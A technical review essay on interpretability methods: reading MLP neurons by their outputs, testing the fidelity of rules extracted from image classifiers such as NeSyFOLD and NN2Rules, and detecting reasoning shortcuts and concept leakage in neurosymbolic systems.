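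Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic studied neurons by their outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains that an MLP neuron always writes the same vector, multiplied by its activation, into the running list of numbers. Looking only at what makes a neuron fire can therefore miss what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John". Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture.

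To read such contributions they used the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which brings out the concepts a model is poised to put into words. They then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and reported three findings:

- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.
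- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure is stronger evidence than a count of coherent activations because it concerns what reaches the rest of the model. It is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one meaning, since it covers only what a neuron adds in a single case. A lens that translates activations into words may also miss contributions that match no word, such as signals that guide where attention heads attend.

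The finding about facts supports Shone and Dunlap's view that facts remain readable, but it also means that a variable such as "the continent of Paris" is unlikely to sit in one neuron. Someone who wants to change that variable alone needs the right combination of neurons, and this is the best remaining argument for learned features. In MIB, directions learned for a specific variable beat selections of standard dimensions by 7 to 12 points on average for the city attributes in Gemma-2. The argument favours DAS more than SAEs, which are supposed to find useful combinations without being told the variable. On the same attributes, SAEs did no better than the standard dimensions they were meant to replace. They are not clearly sparser either, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

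An interchange intervention could compare MLP neurons, SAE features and learned directions. A researcher would pick a RAVEL attribute, such as a city's continent, and use the same search to select equal numbers of each from the same layer. They would then measure on new cities how often intervening on each set changes that attribute and how often it changes others. If a handful of neurons did as well as the learned directions, learned features would be unnecessary for that variable. If they did much worse, readable neurons would still be useful for describing the model, but they would be the wrong units for a claim about where it stores a city's continent.

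## Test extracted rules against the network they describe

The rule "bedroom if the image contains a bed and a pillow and no sink" is a claim about what several of a network's units represent and how those units combine to give an answer. NeSyFOLD (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024), a rule-extraction system, produces rules of this kind. It keeps a trained image classifier up to its last convolutional layer and replaces the later layers with rules. Each step can lose or distort information.

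### From activations to rules

Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers that shows how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. NeSyFOLD condenses the grid to a single number a (the square root of the sum of the squares) and compares it with a threshold:

θ = 0.6 × (average of a) + 0.7 × (standard deviation of a)

Both statistics come from the training images. The filter counts as active (1) if a is greater than θ and as inactive (0) otherwise.

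Suppose a filter's values average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, so that θ = 6 + 2.8 = 8.8. An image with a value of 8.7 gets a 0, while images with values of 8.9 and 30 both get a 1. The network's later layers could respond almost identically to the images at 8.7 and 8.9 and very differently to the one at 30. They could also use the position of the pattern in the image, which the single number leaves out. Because the threshold is below the average, the filter probably counts as active on more than half of the images, so the label "active" may carry little information.

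The zeros and ones form a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter. From this table, the program FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, like "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin". It adds conditions to each rule so that the rule covers images of one class and excludes the others. If a rule still covers some wrong images, the program swaps the two groups and learns when the rule should not apply. One setting fixes the minimum number of training images a rule must cover, which keeps the rule set short but may leave out rare patterns in the network's behaviour.

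NeSyFOLD names a filter using the ten images that activate it most, in which people have already marked the objects. It keeps only the parts of each image where the filter responds, then scores each kind of object by its share of the remaining pixels. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the user allows a margin of 0.1 below the top score, the filter's label is "cabinets, door".

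Padalkar, Wang and Gupta call this score "intersection over union", but their formula divides by the pixels where the filter responds, not by the union of those pixels and the object. This can change the filter's label. Suppose a filter responds to 100 pixels, of which 40 cover a whole lamp and 60 fall on a wall of 10,000 pixels. NeSyFOLD's formula gives the wall 0.60 and the lamp 0.40. True intersection over union gives the wall 60/10,040, or about 0.006, and the lamp 40/100, or 0.40. The formula therefore favours large background objects.

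Padalkar, Wang and Gupta checked the labels on test images that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a label as right if at least one of its objects was visible where the filter responded. The success rate rose with the margin, but that is unsurprising because a longer label has more chances to be right. The check also left out images that the rules misclassified, where a misleading label may do the most harm.

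A stricter check is to remove the object and see whether the unit switches off. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) blur part of an image and accept that region as the evidence for a unit only if blurring it deactivates the unit. They acknowledge that blurred images are unlike the ones the network was trained on, so a unit may switch off because of the blur itself.

### NeSyViT explains a different network

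*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adapts the method to vision transformers. Its system, NeSyViT, replaces the transformer's classification layer with a new layer of 128 units. Training makes the outputs for images of the same class more similar, pushes each unit's output towards 0 or 1, and keeps most units at 0. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 therefore loses little, and FOLD-SE-M learns rules from them as before.

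For photographs of bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, three rules reach 99% accuracy:

1. Bedroom if "bed".
2. Bathroom if not "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range".
3. Kitchen if "refrigerator".

The second rule looks absurd alone, but the program uses the first rule that applies, so the second makes sense for an image without a bed. The labels are a bigger problem. Padalkar and Gupta report that only the "bed" unit responds clearly to its object, while the other two respond to mixtures. So the rules can be 99% accurate even though two of their three conditions have unreliable names.

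The rules describe the altered network, so their fidelity to the original transformer has to be measured separately. Padalkar and Gupta compare the accuracy of the rules and the original transformer, but not their answers to individual images. On a task with ten kinds of room, the rules were right on 94% of images and the original transformer on 76%. If both figures refer to the same images, the two must disagree on at least 18% of them, so the rules' fidelity to the original transformer is at most 82%.

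The accuracy gain doesn't show that rules classify better than an ordinary output layer, because the ordinary transformer did not get the new training. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary output layer on the same 128 units.

### Accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility

The usual criteria for extracted rules go back to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, define them as follows:

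- **Accuracy:** how often the rules give the true answer.
- **Fidelity:** how often the rules give the network's answer.
- **Consistency:** how far the rules give the same answers when researchers train the network again and repeat the extraction.
- **Comprehensibility:** how easily people can understand the rules, judged by the number of rules and of conditions in each.

They also list completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. The three room rules are incomplete because none applies to an image in which the "bed" unit is inactive, the second rule's unit is active and the third rule's unit is inactive. Such an image gets no answer.

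The table gives fidelity and rule-set size for NeSyFOLD and two versions that retrain the network to make extraction easier. Size is the total number of conditions in all the rules. "Sparse training" uses Elite BackProp to concentrate each class in a few filters. The "near-binary filters" version comes from *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It assigns a few randomly chosen filters to each class and trains them to be close to 1 for that class and 0 for others. For NeSyViT, only the size is available.

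| Task | NeSyFOLD | Sparse training | Near-binary filters | NeSyViT size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 93%, size 28 | 93%, size 12 | 98%, size 5 | 2 |
| 3 kinds of room | 85%, size 49 | 87%, size 16 | 95%, size 7 | 3 |
| 5 kinds of room | 67%, size 131 | 70%, size 30 | 75%, size 8 | 5 |
| 10 kinds of room | 46%, size 131 | 49%, size 65 | 63%, size 29 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 75%, size 418 | 85%, size 99 | 95%, size 43 | 51 |
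| Average of all seven tasks | 78%, size 120 | 80%, size 36 | 87%, size 17 | 12 |

When classifying ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules disagree with the network more often than they agree, so even if they are readable, they summarize it poorly. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues attribute this to converting the filter outputs to zeros and ones after training. Their results support this explanation, since training the filters to give near-binary outputs cut the average accuracy gap between network and rules from 12 points to 3. But their training also concentrates each class in a few filters, which may itself help the rule learner.

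The higher fidelity score measures how closely the rules agree with the retrained network. That's fine for a developer who is free to retrain, but an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use would get rules that describe a different classifier.

These papers report less about consistency. They give averages over five runs, and NeSyFOLD's standard deviations are mostly small, though fidelity on traffic signs with sparse training varied by 13 points. These figures show how much the scores vary, but not whether rule sets from different runs give the same answers to the same images. For example, two rule sets could each have 80% fidelity but disagree with the network on different images.

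The size of a rule set is a convenient measure of comprehensibility, and Padalkar, Wang and Gupta justify it by an earlier study in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret. But it counts the label "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" as one condition, just like "bed". It also ignores order, although a reader has to read the first two rules in a list to interpret the third. More classes also need more rules, so a size of 51 is very compact for 43 traffic signs but would not be for two kinds of room.

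A rule set's total size matters most to someone who wants to understand the whole classifier. For a single decision, the number and length of the rules involved are more useful. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which extracts rules for predicting the next event in a sequence, reports the average number of conditions per rule and the number of active rules per prediction. Simplifying the rules reduced both, but accuracy rose on some datasets and fell on others.

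### How high fidelity can mislead

Accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity. In one experiment, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues trained a network to have near-binary filters but not to classify images. On average, the network classified 26% of images correctly and the extracted rules 79%, and the rules' fidelity to the network was 24%. These rules were slightly more accurate than those from sparse training (78%), but useless as a description of the network.

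The rules in this experiment were right 79% of the time, while the network was right only 26% of the time. Rules fitted to the network's answers could hardly be that much more accurate than the network, so FOLD-SE-M must have learned from the true classes. Its rules therefore agree with a good network largely because both are usually right.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, provide a baseline for this kind of agreement. They trained small networks on four tables of data, such as census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each network, they trained one decision tree on the network's predictions, using a simplified version of a method called TREPAN, and another on the true labels, without using the network.

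| Data | Fidelity of tree trained on the network's answers | Fidelity of tree trained on the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 82.0% |
| Nursery admissions | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 95.1% | 93.1% |

On nursery admissions, a fidelity of 98.4% is no evidence that the tree captures anything specific to the network. The contraception data are more informative because the task is hard. The network is right only 65% of the time, so a tree that agrees with it on 94% of cases must have learned some of the network's mistakes. A fidelity score should therefore come with the score of a model trained only on the true answers.

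Unequal classes can inflate fidelity further. Suppose a network screens 1,000 loan applications for fraud and outputs "no" for 950 of them. The single rule "always no" has 95% fidelity. Another rule set matches 900 of the 950 "no" outputs and 45 of the 50 "yes" outputs, so its fidelity is 94.5%. The second rule set scores lower, but only it helps explain why the network flags an application as fraud.

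Even rules with equal fidelity in every class can have different conditions. If nearly every bedroom photograph shows both a bed and a pillow, "bedroom if bed" and "bedroom if pillow" agree with the network about equally often, whichever object the network relies on. The same is true of filters. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes a version of NeSyFOLD that first groups filters with similar activation grids. When two filters are nearly always active together, a rule learner can use either one, so its choice is weak evidence of which one the network needs.

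### Better tests of fidelity

Measuring fidelity separately for each class exposes the "always no" rule, which matches 100% of the network's "no" answers and 0% of its "yes" answers. The other rule set matches 95% of the "no" answers and 90% of the "yes" answers. Cohen's κ is 0 for "always no" and 0.59 for the other rule set. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) reports a real example, in which an ordinary network learned to always give the most frequent answer in 2 of 30 training runs. Its macro F1, a score that weights every class equally, was 0.39. With two classes, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%, which makes the failure much harder to notice.

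Fidelity on the network's errors shows whether the rules describe the network or merely the task. Lal and Mithal measured it on the same test data. On the cars data, the fidelity of the tree trained on the network's answers fell from 95.1% overall to 38.5% on errors. The scores are consistent with only 13 errors in total, of which the tree matched 5, so the exact percentage means little. On the much larger income data, fidelity fell less, from 94.9% to 85.5%. The published Mary and John circuit had the same weakness, but more severely. People often read rules to find out why a network went wrong, so fidelity on errors is worth reporting alongside overall fidelity.

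To tell correlated conditions apart, researchers need data in which one occurs without the other, such as photographs of bare mattresses and of sofas with pillows. If the network classifies the bare mattress as a bedroom but not the sofa, the result is consistent with the rule about the bed and contradicts the rule about the pillow.

When the rules name units inside the network, researchers can test them by intervention. For a NeSyFOLD rule that names filter 54, the test would go as follows:

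1. Choose images on which the rules would change their answer if filter 54 became inactive.
2. Replace the filter's grid of activations with one from an image on which it is inactive.
3. Run the network's original later layers and record the new answer.
4. Count how often this matches the answer that the rules now give.

If the rules predict a change on 100 images and the network makes the same change on 80, that is good evidence that the network uses the filter much as the rule says. If it does so on only 10, the rule may still be a good summary, but it does not describe how the network decides. Similar filters may also compensate for the one switched off, so the test is worth repeating with the whole group off. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta do not report a test of this kind, although the original network still has the later layers needed to run it. In NeSyViT the test would be pointless, because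 the rules themselves make the decision.

There is reason to expect some rules to fail this test. Geng, Jiang and colleagues added features in order of their contribution to a network's answer until they had the smallest set that reproduced it. For one class in a vision transformer, one feature counted as active in 78.1% of the images but belonged to this set in only 10.0%. A rule learner that is given only whether each feature is active may well include this one in a rule, because it is active in most images of the class. The network may still use the feature in more than 10.0% of the images, since features outside the set also contribute to its scores. Measuring how much those features matter requires intervening on them.

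### Exact rules and their price

For some networks, it's possible to derive rules that match the network on every possible input. Lal and Mithal's method, NN2Rules, works from the weights and needs no sample of the network's answers. They illustrate it with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden neurons:

n₁ = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

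n₂ = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

Each word equals 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if not. The network outputs "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. For a big red tomato, n₁ = 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ = 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the output is "ripe". A medium red tomato gives the same values. For a small red tomato and for every yellow one, both neurons are 0. The exact rule is therefore "ripe if red and either medium or big".

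Trying every input is impractical for larger networks. NN2Rules instead uses the fact that a ReLU neuron outputs either 0 or a weighted sum of its inputs. For each neuron in the first layer, it finds the combinations of input values that lead to each case. It then combines these conditions layer by layer until it reaches the output. By construction, the rules match the network's output 100% of the time, including on unfamiliar data and on inputs the network gets wrong.

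The drawback is the number of rules. Lal and Mithal used networks with only nine hidden neurons, in layers of six and three, and sorted every numerical input into three ranges. The table gives the number of rules for a positive answer. The short list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Data | Exact rules | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity of short list on errors |
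|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The exact list for the income data is about seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 distinct positive examples in the training data. This is partly because NN2Rules processes the input features in a fixed order, which can split one simple rule into several longer ones. The short list of 553 rules is nearly as faithful on data of the same kind, but it lacks the guarantee. The 12,249 rules it omits cover feature combinations absent from the training data, some of which may appear in a different population.

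Shortening the rule list is not always worthwhile. For nursery admissions, it removed only 38 of 280 rules but lowered fidelity on the network's errors to 53.1%.

Even exact fidelity shows only behavioural faithfulness. The tomato rule mentions neither hidden neuron, so it can't be used to predict the effect of setting n₁ to 0.

Most networks in use are far too large for this approach. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks. *NEUROLOGIC*, which proposes a rule extraction method for deep networks such as transformers, describes existing methods as mostly limited to small, fully connected networks and dependent on demanding layer-by-layer work. An approximate rule set is therefore the practical choice for an image classifier or a language model, and its fidelity has to be measured on the cases where people will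 rely on it.

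## Test whether a neurosymbolic system's symbols mean what they say

Readable rules that make the decision themselves don't need to be checked for how faithfully they summarise another network, but they still depend on a neural component to supply their symbols. Suppose a system that adds handwritten digits outputs "the first digit is 1, the second is 4, and 1 + 4 = 5" when the images show a 3 and a 2. The arithmetic is valid and the answer is correct, but the explanation is false because it misidentifies both digits.

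### Right sums from wrong digits

The example comes from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of this kind of failure. A classifier reads each of two images separately, and fixed arithmetic adds the results. The training data consist of images of 3 and 2 labelled 5, and images of 4 and 5 labelled 9. The individual images have no digit labels.

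| Image of | Intended reading | Another reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the readings in the last column, the sums are 1 + 4 = 5 and 3 + 6 = 9, so the system gets both sums right even though it misreads every digit. The error shows up when someone gives it a 3 and a 4, because it computes 1 + 3 and answers 4 instead of 7.

Let a(d) be the system's reading of an image of the digit d. Training requires only that a(3) + a(2) = 5 and a(4) + a(5) = 9. With digits from 0 to 9, six pairs satisfy the first equation and ten satisfy the second, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. More images of the same pairs would not rule out any of them. Different labels or different pairs would help, as the table shows.

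| Training labels | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, plus "5 and 5 make 10" and "5 and 3 make 8" | 1 |

Reading 2 as 3 and 3 as 2 changes neither the sum nor the product, and neither does swapping 4 and 5. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that sums and products together leave only the correct reading. This mistake is easy to make by hand, which is a good reason to check by computer.

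### A formal definition

Let g be the true concepts in an input and β the fixed rules that turn concepts into an answer. Let α describe how the trained system reads concepts, so that it predicts α(g) when the truth is g. The intended system has α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is an α that differs from this for at least one g but still satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

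Marconato and colleagues apply the definition to a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights always stops when it should, but its explanation for stopping at a pedestrian is that the light is red. The confusion is harmless if only the right action on this task matters. It becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road.

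The number of shortcuts is the number of readings α that satisfy the equation, minus one for the intended reading. This counts only shortcuts in which the system always reads the same concepts the same way, but a system can also mix several such shortcuts. The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the readings the architecture allows.

The number of possible shortcuts can depend heavily on the architecture. In one small task, a system receives images of two bits and has to output whether the bits differ. If one network processes both images together, it can label each of the four combinations in two ways without changing the answer. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible labelings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the same classifier has to label each image separately, the only shortcut left is to label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

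In general, when a network reads the whole input at once, each answer shared by M combinations multiplies the number of possible readings by Mᴹ. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that answer alone multiplies the number by ten billion. But if a single classifier reads each digit separately and the training data include every pair, addition has no shortcuts, because two images of the same digit d must add up to 2d. Whether a set of rules is safe therefore depends on the data and the architecture.

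### How symmetries permit shortcuts

Shortcuts exist because the rules treat some concepts alike. For example, the condition "pedestrian or red light" stays the same when the two are swapped. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) express this as a constraint problem. The unknowns are the system's readings, and the constraints come from the rules and the training labels. A task has no shortcuts if the problem has exactly one solution.

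In one of their examples, the system has to learn to read images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 from two facts: the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. Even if the system must use each digit exactly once, eight ways of assigning digits to images fit both facts, because it can swap 0 with 3, swap 1 with 2, swap the two pairs with each other, or combine these swaps.

An obvious check is to try every swap of two digits and see whether the constraints still hold. A task passes if every swap breaks them. Takemura and colleagues prove that a shortcut-free task must pass this check when each concept is used once, but a task can pass and still have shortcuts. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the only constraint is that each digit is one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, but no swap of two digits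 turns one into another because that takes a rotation of all three.

They therefore use a solver to search for every alternative. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases, but the search took about half a second or less on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024. rsbench covers arithmetic with handwritten digits, logic puzzles about coloured shapes, and driving scenes, and it includes the true concepts as well as the answers.

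| Task | Concepts to read | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each concept once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (do two bits differ?) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of two even or two odd digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (shapes and colours) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
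| BDD-OIA (real driving scenes) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving scenes) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The search stopped at 10,000. For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up samples to represent the training data, and for Kandinsky they also cut the number of concepts from 18 to 8. More data could rule out some of these shortcuts, so the large numbers indicate that the rules are loose but don't measure how many shortcuts remain after full training.

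The one-to-one shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd maps every digit to the one five places away, so 0 becomes 5 and 7 becomes 2. The training pair 0 and 6 becomes 5 and 1, which still add up to 6, and the pair 2 and 8 becomes 7 and 3, which still add up to 10.

Published counts of shortcuts differ even for this small task. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports 49 rather than 35. A count should be reported with the encoding that produced it. rsbench includes a tool, countrss, that estimates the number by approximate counting, which suits tasks with too many shortcuts to list.

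Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair that fixes the correct reading of one concept at a time until no shortcut is left. The digit tasks needed one or two fixes. BDD-OIA needed 21 and Kandinsky 8, which is every concept in each task, so the repair supplied the whole answer. On SDD-OIA the repair failed within 100 rounds, and on CLE4EVR it failed when it chose the fixes greedily. They connect the SDD-OIA failure with the hardness of finding the smallest repair. That seems wrong, because each round fixes a concept that was still open, so 21 rounds should always be enough for SDD-OIA and 8 for CLE4EVR. The implementation or the encoding is a more likely cause.

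### When a symmetry measure misleads

Evaluators can also use symmetry to group shortcuts. If renaming the concept values turns every solution of the rules into another solution, two shortcuts that differ only by this renaming are the same failure. Takemura and colleagues' definition applies a single renaming to every concept in the task. This works for digits, which all take values from the same list, but many benchmarks mix colours, shapes and materials, which take values from different lists.

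In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) examined what happens if someone applies the definition to such a benchmark anyway. CLE4EVR's rule requires two objects to match in colour, shape and material. With two colours, three shapes and two materials, 12 combinations satisfy it. The most direct way to get a single list of values is to number the entries for each attribute and pad the shorter lists. The only renaming that then preserves the rule swaps the first two entries in every list, so it exchanges red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star at once.

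This renaming links the 12 solutions into six groups of two. Of the 66 possible pairs of solutions, 60 remain unlinked, so 90.91% of pairs look like unrelated failures. If each attribute gets its own renaming, all 12 solutions are linked and the figure is 0%. The padded version also depends on the order of the shapes in a configuration file. When Xu reordered them, the swap left out a different shape, although the rule was the same.

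Takemura and colleagues did not report the 90.91%, and Xu does not dispute their counts. The lesson applies to anyone who uses the published definition on a mixed benchmark without checking the encoding. A result of 0% means that the alternatives are all renamings of one another, not that the task has no shortcuts. Sensible definitions can also give different results. When the objects' sizes, which the rule ignores, are included, allowing one renaming per kind of attribute leaves 44.86% of pairs unlinked, while allowing one per attribute of each object leaves none.

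Xu also trained models on digit arithmetic and looked for cases with a right answer but wrong digits. There were 94 in ten training runs, and all of them involved a product of zero. The theory predicts errors there, because if one image shows a 0, the system can misread the other as any digit and still get the right product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the errors moved to cases involving 7. But ordinary, independent misreadings would have produced about 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the 9.4 observed. Most of the 94 may therefore be independent misreadings that happened not to change the product, rather than systematic ones that training had rewarded.

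### Measures for a trained system

Counting shortcuts only shows what could go wrong. The direct way to test whether a particular system has gone wrong is to label the concepts in some new inputs and report concept accuracy beside label accuracy. In the example with four digits, label accuracy is 100% and concept accuracy is 0%. A table of true against predicted concepts shows which concepts the system confuses. If some concepts are rare, the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, is more informative than accuracy.

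rsbench also measures concept collapse, the share of available concepts that the system never predicts:

collapse = 1 − (concepts the system predicts at least once) / (all concepts)

Marra and colleagues describe a task that makes collapse easy. The system sees three images of digits and is told only that the first two digits add up to the third, not what any of the sums are. Reading every image as 0 satisfies the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. This uses only one of the ten digits, so the collapse is 0.9. The shortcut that moves every digit five places uses all ten digits, so its collapse is 0, even though it is never right. Low collapse is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the correct concepts.

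When labelling concepts is too expensive, tests on new combinations can expose some shortcuts. MNIST-EvenOdd trains on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, always two even or two odd, and tests on others. The five-place shortcut gives the right answer for every training pair, but for the new pair 0 and 1 it computes 5 + 6 and answers 11 instead of 1. Testing new combinations doesn't expose every shortcut. If the task is to tell whether two bits differ, a system that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is correct on all four combinations. Detecting that error requires a different question, such as "are both bits 1?"

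Another option is to train several systems on the same answers and compare their concepts. If they all get the answers right but disagree about what is in the images, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Agreement is less informative, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. A method called bears trains the systems to disagree where the rules allow it, and Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten systems are enough in practice. Averaging the systems' predictions lowers confidence in the ambiguous concepts. A single system tends to be very confident about concepts it has wrong, so its confidence usually doesn't reveal the problem.

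### What concept labels and prototypes achieve

The obvious remedy is to label some concepts during training as well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested how few labels are enough. For each digit c they labelled one image, which the network turns into a list of numbers p_c, called a prototype. The network turns a new image into a list z, and the probability that it shows digit c is

P(c) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − p_k‖²)

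where the sum runs over all digits k. An image close to the prototype for 3 is probably a 3. When training on the sums adjusts the network, it has to work with these distances, which makes it harder to attach the name "3" to images of something else.

They added prototypes to three existing systems that connect the rules to the network in different ways. DeepProbLog uses probabilities, Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth, and Semantic Loss penalises predictions that break the rules. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies. The table gives concept accuracy in per cent. Kand-Logic is a puzzle about the shapes and colours in a picture.

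| Task and system | No concept labels | Labels, ordinary network | Labels, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 8 | 64 | 97 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 13 | 51 | 95 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 8 | 52 | 98 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 39 | 92 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 36 | 90 | 91 |
| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 35 | 91 | 92 |

Prototypes made a large difference on the digits but added only one or two points on Kand-Logic, where nearly all of the gain came from having labels at all.

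Andolfi and Giunchiglia also compared prototypes with three other remedies on the digit task: labelling every image that contains a 4 or a 9, making the network reconstruct its input, and encouraging it to use all the digits equally. None worked well alone. Together they brought the concept F1 score to 0.98 for DeepProbLog and 0.95 for Logic Tensor Networks, about the same as prototypes, but only to 0.35 for Semantic Loss, against 0.98 with prototypes. The comparison is not quite even, because the prototypes had one example of each of the ten digits, while the combined remedies had many examples of only two. Having examples of every concept clearly matters, since on Kand-Logic leaving one concept without any cut DeepProbLog's F1 from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving out two cut it to 0.42.

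Real driving scenes are much harder. With 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16. The standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.15, so even this small gain is uncertain. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the system used many more of its concepts, but it still mostly got them wrong. The method assumes that images of the same concept end up close together, which is plausible for a handwritten 3 but less so for "there is an obstacle ahead". According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, no remedy tried on BDD-OIA has eliminated its shortcuts.

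### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is usually trained with concept labels, but it must also learn how to get from concepts to the answer, which creates additional ways to be right for the wrong reasons. Without concept labels, a model could label red lights "green" and learn to stop at green. Marconato and colleagues call such combinations joint reasoning shortcuts and note that high concept accuracy does not guarantee that the model has learned the correct rules.

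Leakage can occur even when every concept is predicted correctly. The model passes on a score for each concept, and the exact score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a model has to tell hotel rooms from bedrooms at home, its only concept is "has a bed", and every room in the data has one. The network learns to output 0.95 for hotel rooms and 0.75 for bedrooms at home, and the program labels anything above 0.85 a hotel room. Concept and label accuracy are both 100%, but having a bed cannot be the reason for either label. Inspecting the program would not reveal the problem, because the label does depend only on the "has a bed" score.

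There are several ways to measure leakage. In the invented example, half of the rooms are hotel rooms.

| Test | Result in the example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer from the true concepts | 50% correct | The concept alone is useless here |
| Predict the answer from the model's scores | 100% correct | The scores carry something extra |
| Round the scores to 0 or 1, then predict | 50% correct | The extra information is in the exact values |

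The comparison is based on the conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c), which is how much information the scores ĉ add about the answer y once the true concepts c are known. It is 0 without leakage and 1 bit in the example. In practice, a researcher can train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare them on new images.

Rounding alone is a less reliable test. A score of 0.6 may reflect doubt about a half-hidden bed, and rounding removes that too, so some loss of accuracy is normal. The scores may also contain extra information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can replace each score with the average score for images in which the concept is present or absent to the same degree, and count how many answers change. Leakage also makes a model harder to correct by hand, since a user who sets "has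 a bed" to 1 overwrites any other information in the score.

### Language models with solvers

When a language model translates a problem and a solver does the reasoning, the symbols are the terms and formulas the model writes. A sound solver derives only what follows from those formulas, but its soundness does not guarantee that the model translated the problem correctly.

As with the digits, a system can reach the right answer from a wrong translation. One example is the problem "Every student who passed received a certificate. Ana is a student who passed. Did Ana receive a certificate?" If the first sentence is carelessly translated as "every student received a certificate", the solver correctly derives "yes" from it, which is also the right answer to the original problem. If the question is about Ben, a student who did not pass, the solver again derives "yes", but the right answer is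 that it can't be determined from the text.

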